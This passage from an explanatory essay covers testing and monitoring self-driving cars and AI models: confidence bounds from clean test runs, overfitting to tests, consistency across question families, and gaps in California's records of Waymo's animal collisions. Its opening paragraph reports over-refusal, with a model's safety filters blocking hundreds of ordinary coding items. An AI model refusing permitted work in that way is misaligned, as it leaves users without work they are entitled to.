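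Anthropic ran these tests without the additional safeguards it uses in its products. In *GlobeBench* (2026), which tests how well models simulate text-based environments, Fable 5.1 refused 40.9% of the items. It refused 374 of 526 items about code but only 11 of 334 about games, mainly because filters meant to stop cyberattacks can also block ordinary IT work. This result is compatible with Anthropic's 0% because the requests and the safeguards were both different. But a developer who wants to know what users will experience needs to test the whole system with its filters on.

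### What a clean result shows

Suppose the car passes 300 tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 1% and 300 tests, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A car that failed at least 1% of the time would be unlikely to pass them all, so the designer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. After *n* tests without a failure, the upper limit at this confidence level is roughly 3/*n*. Showing that the car fails less than once in 10,000 cases would therefore take about 30,000 tests without a failure.

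The engineer Koopman used similar arithmetic when he told The Frisc, a San Francisco news site, that a company needs 300 million miles without a death to be confident that its cars are at least as safe as human drivers. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven. A single death would raise the requirement to about 475 million miles. Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles without a driver by then.

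The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the cases the car will meet. Three hundred frames from one video of a dog are closer to one test than to 300. If 5% of real encounters involve kinds of animal that were missing from the tests, and the car mishandles half of those encounters, it will fail in at least 2.5% of all encounters despite passing every test. The limit applies only to the software version the designer tested. Waymo's school-bus problem, for example, began with a software update.

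A test loses its value if the designer uses it to fix the specification. Someone who patches every failure and reruns the same 300 tests will eventually get a perfect score. But a list of 300 patches, one for each test, would get the same score without covering any new case. A learning program can similarly memorise its training examples, which is why Anthropic also tested Claude on scenarios unlike the ones it had trained on.

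Using a test to choose between versions can make its results misleading, even if nobody trains on it. Suppose a company builds 20 versions of its software and runs each on the same 300 tests. Each version has a failure rate of 1%, and they fail on different cases. Each has about a 5% chance of passing every test, so there is a 63% chance that at least one does. If the company releases that version, it will probably believe the software is safer than it is. It needs new tests to check the version it chose.

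### One correct answer and sixteen

Even on a new test, one correct answer doesn't show that a system can handle that kind of case reliably. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) studied this using simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They wrote 544 questions in 136 families of four. The questions in each family require the same skill but differ in details such as names, wording or layout. Eighteen models answered each question six times.

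The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. The researchers also estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this measure.

| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
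| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been independent, it would have got a question right in all 16 runs only about 70% of the time. It did much better because it tended to get the same questions wrong every time. But getting one question wrong only weakly predicted failure on the others in its family. A designer with time for 16 tests will therefore learn more by varying the scene, such as having a cat approach from the left, from the right, in the rain or from behind a parked van, than by running the same scene 16 times.

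Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any wrong answer had errors on only one of the four questions. Someone who tested one question picked at random from such a family would miss the problem three times out of four.

These error rates are probably higher than in everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that some earlier model had got wrong. They also released only 112 of the questions so that developers couldn't train on the rest. Many models solved at least one question in each of the 136 families, but the 95% confidence interval for that 100% success rate goes down to 97.3%.

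About 73% of the wrong answers came from errors of visual perception, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text.

### Monitoring after release

Once the cars are on the road, they will encounter cases that no test included. Rule-based software should log every case in which no rule applied and it used the default. A system with learned weights always produces an answer, so its designer needs another way to spot unfamiliar cases. The software can compare each new case with the most similar one in its training data and log the new case if the difference is unusually large.

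Neither method catches a case that the software misreads. If the classifier labels a fox as a dog, the encounter matches a rule and looks familiar. If the software never registers a cat, as probably happened with KitKat, it logs nothing unusual. The company therefore also needs reports from passengers and bystanders, and people to review a random sample of encounters that appear ordinary.

The designer should record the case that prompted each patch, the feature that made the old verdict wrong, and the reason for the new one. Suppose three patches tell the car to brake for cats, foxes and rabbits. If all three reasons are about suffering, the designer probably needs a principle about suffering. If the reasons are about grieving owners, the fox doesn't belong with the other two. The records also help anyone who later wants to remove a patch see what might go wrong.

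The rate of new patches is informative too. Suppose again that the specification handles 200 rare kinds of encounter badly, each making up one encounter in 10,000. If every patch fully fixes one kind, the designer will write about 126 patches during the first 10,000 encounters, 47 during the next 10,000 and 17 during the 10,000 after that. If the number instead stays near 50 per 10,000 encounters, the patches may be too narrow, or they may be causing new failures. In either case, the designer should suspect that the principle behind the patches is wrong.

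Continued patching can have other explanations. A long tail of even rarer cases would slow the decline in patches, and changes in the world or the rest of the software may require new ones, as new computer parts did for XCON. The recorded reasons should help the designer tell these explanations apart. The designer should also count patches per encounter, because a growing fleet will meet more strange cases even if the specification is improving.

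### What California's records left out

Monitoring depends on consistent records, but California's records of Waymo's collisions with animals were inconsistent. The Frisc examined the reports Waymo filed with the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) for 2024 and 2025. The reports included a raccoon on Highway 280 and a vacuum cleaner on Bayshore Boulevard, but not KitKat or the dog hit in the Western Addition. Someone who relied on them would have underestimated how often Waymo's cars hit pets.

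Waymo had reported both collisions with pets to the federal regulator, NHTSA, so it was not hiding them. A spokeswoman explained that the DMV's crash reports cover only testing, and that most of Waymo's driving in California counts as commercial service. The DMV agreed that Waymo did not have to report either collision to the state. The raccoon collision may appear in the DMV's records because a human was at the wheel. The record of the vacuum cleaner collision is harder to explain, since the car was driving itself. Whether a collision entered the state's records seems to have depended more on the car's permit than on what it hit.

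Combining several sources gives a more complete count of collisions. *Waymo hits a dog*, a post by the animal-welfare campaign group No Kill Advocacy Center, cites public data showing that Waymo's cars had at least 14 collisions with animals, killing five, from mid-2021 to the time of the dog's death. But a count doesn't show why the collisions happened, and Waymo often says in its reports only that a vehicle "made contact" with something. To find the cause, an investigator would need to know what the software detected and when, how it classified the animal, which rule or weights it applied, and how it scored the alternatives.

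California's DMV was rewriting its rules when The Frisc published its article. The planned rules would require companies to report collisions whether or not the car was being tested. They would also cover "phantom braking", in which a car brakes hard for an object that doesn't exist, so the state would have data on needless braking as well as on failures to avoid a collision.

### From symptom to cause

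With good records, a designer can replay a failure in simulation. The designer first corrects what the software perceived, for example by telling it that the object ahead is a cat. If the car then does the right thing, the specification was not at fault. If it still does the wrong thing, the pattern of its decisions in similar cases can help identify the cause.

| Symptom | Likely cause |
|---|---|
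| The car identifies a cat correctly, but no instruction applies and it drives on | Missing rule |
| Two instructions apply to a guide dog on a motorway and require different actions | Conflicting rules |
| The car brakes for a dog on a lead but not for the same dog without one | Wrong property |
| The car brakes sensibly for one dog but swerves for three at too great a risk to people | Wrong weight |
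| The log shows no animal, the wrong animal, or the right one too late to stop | Failed perception |
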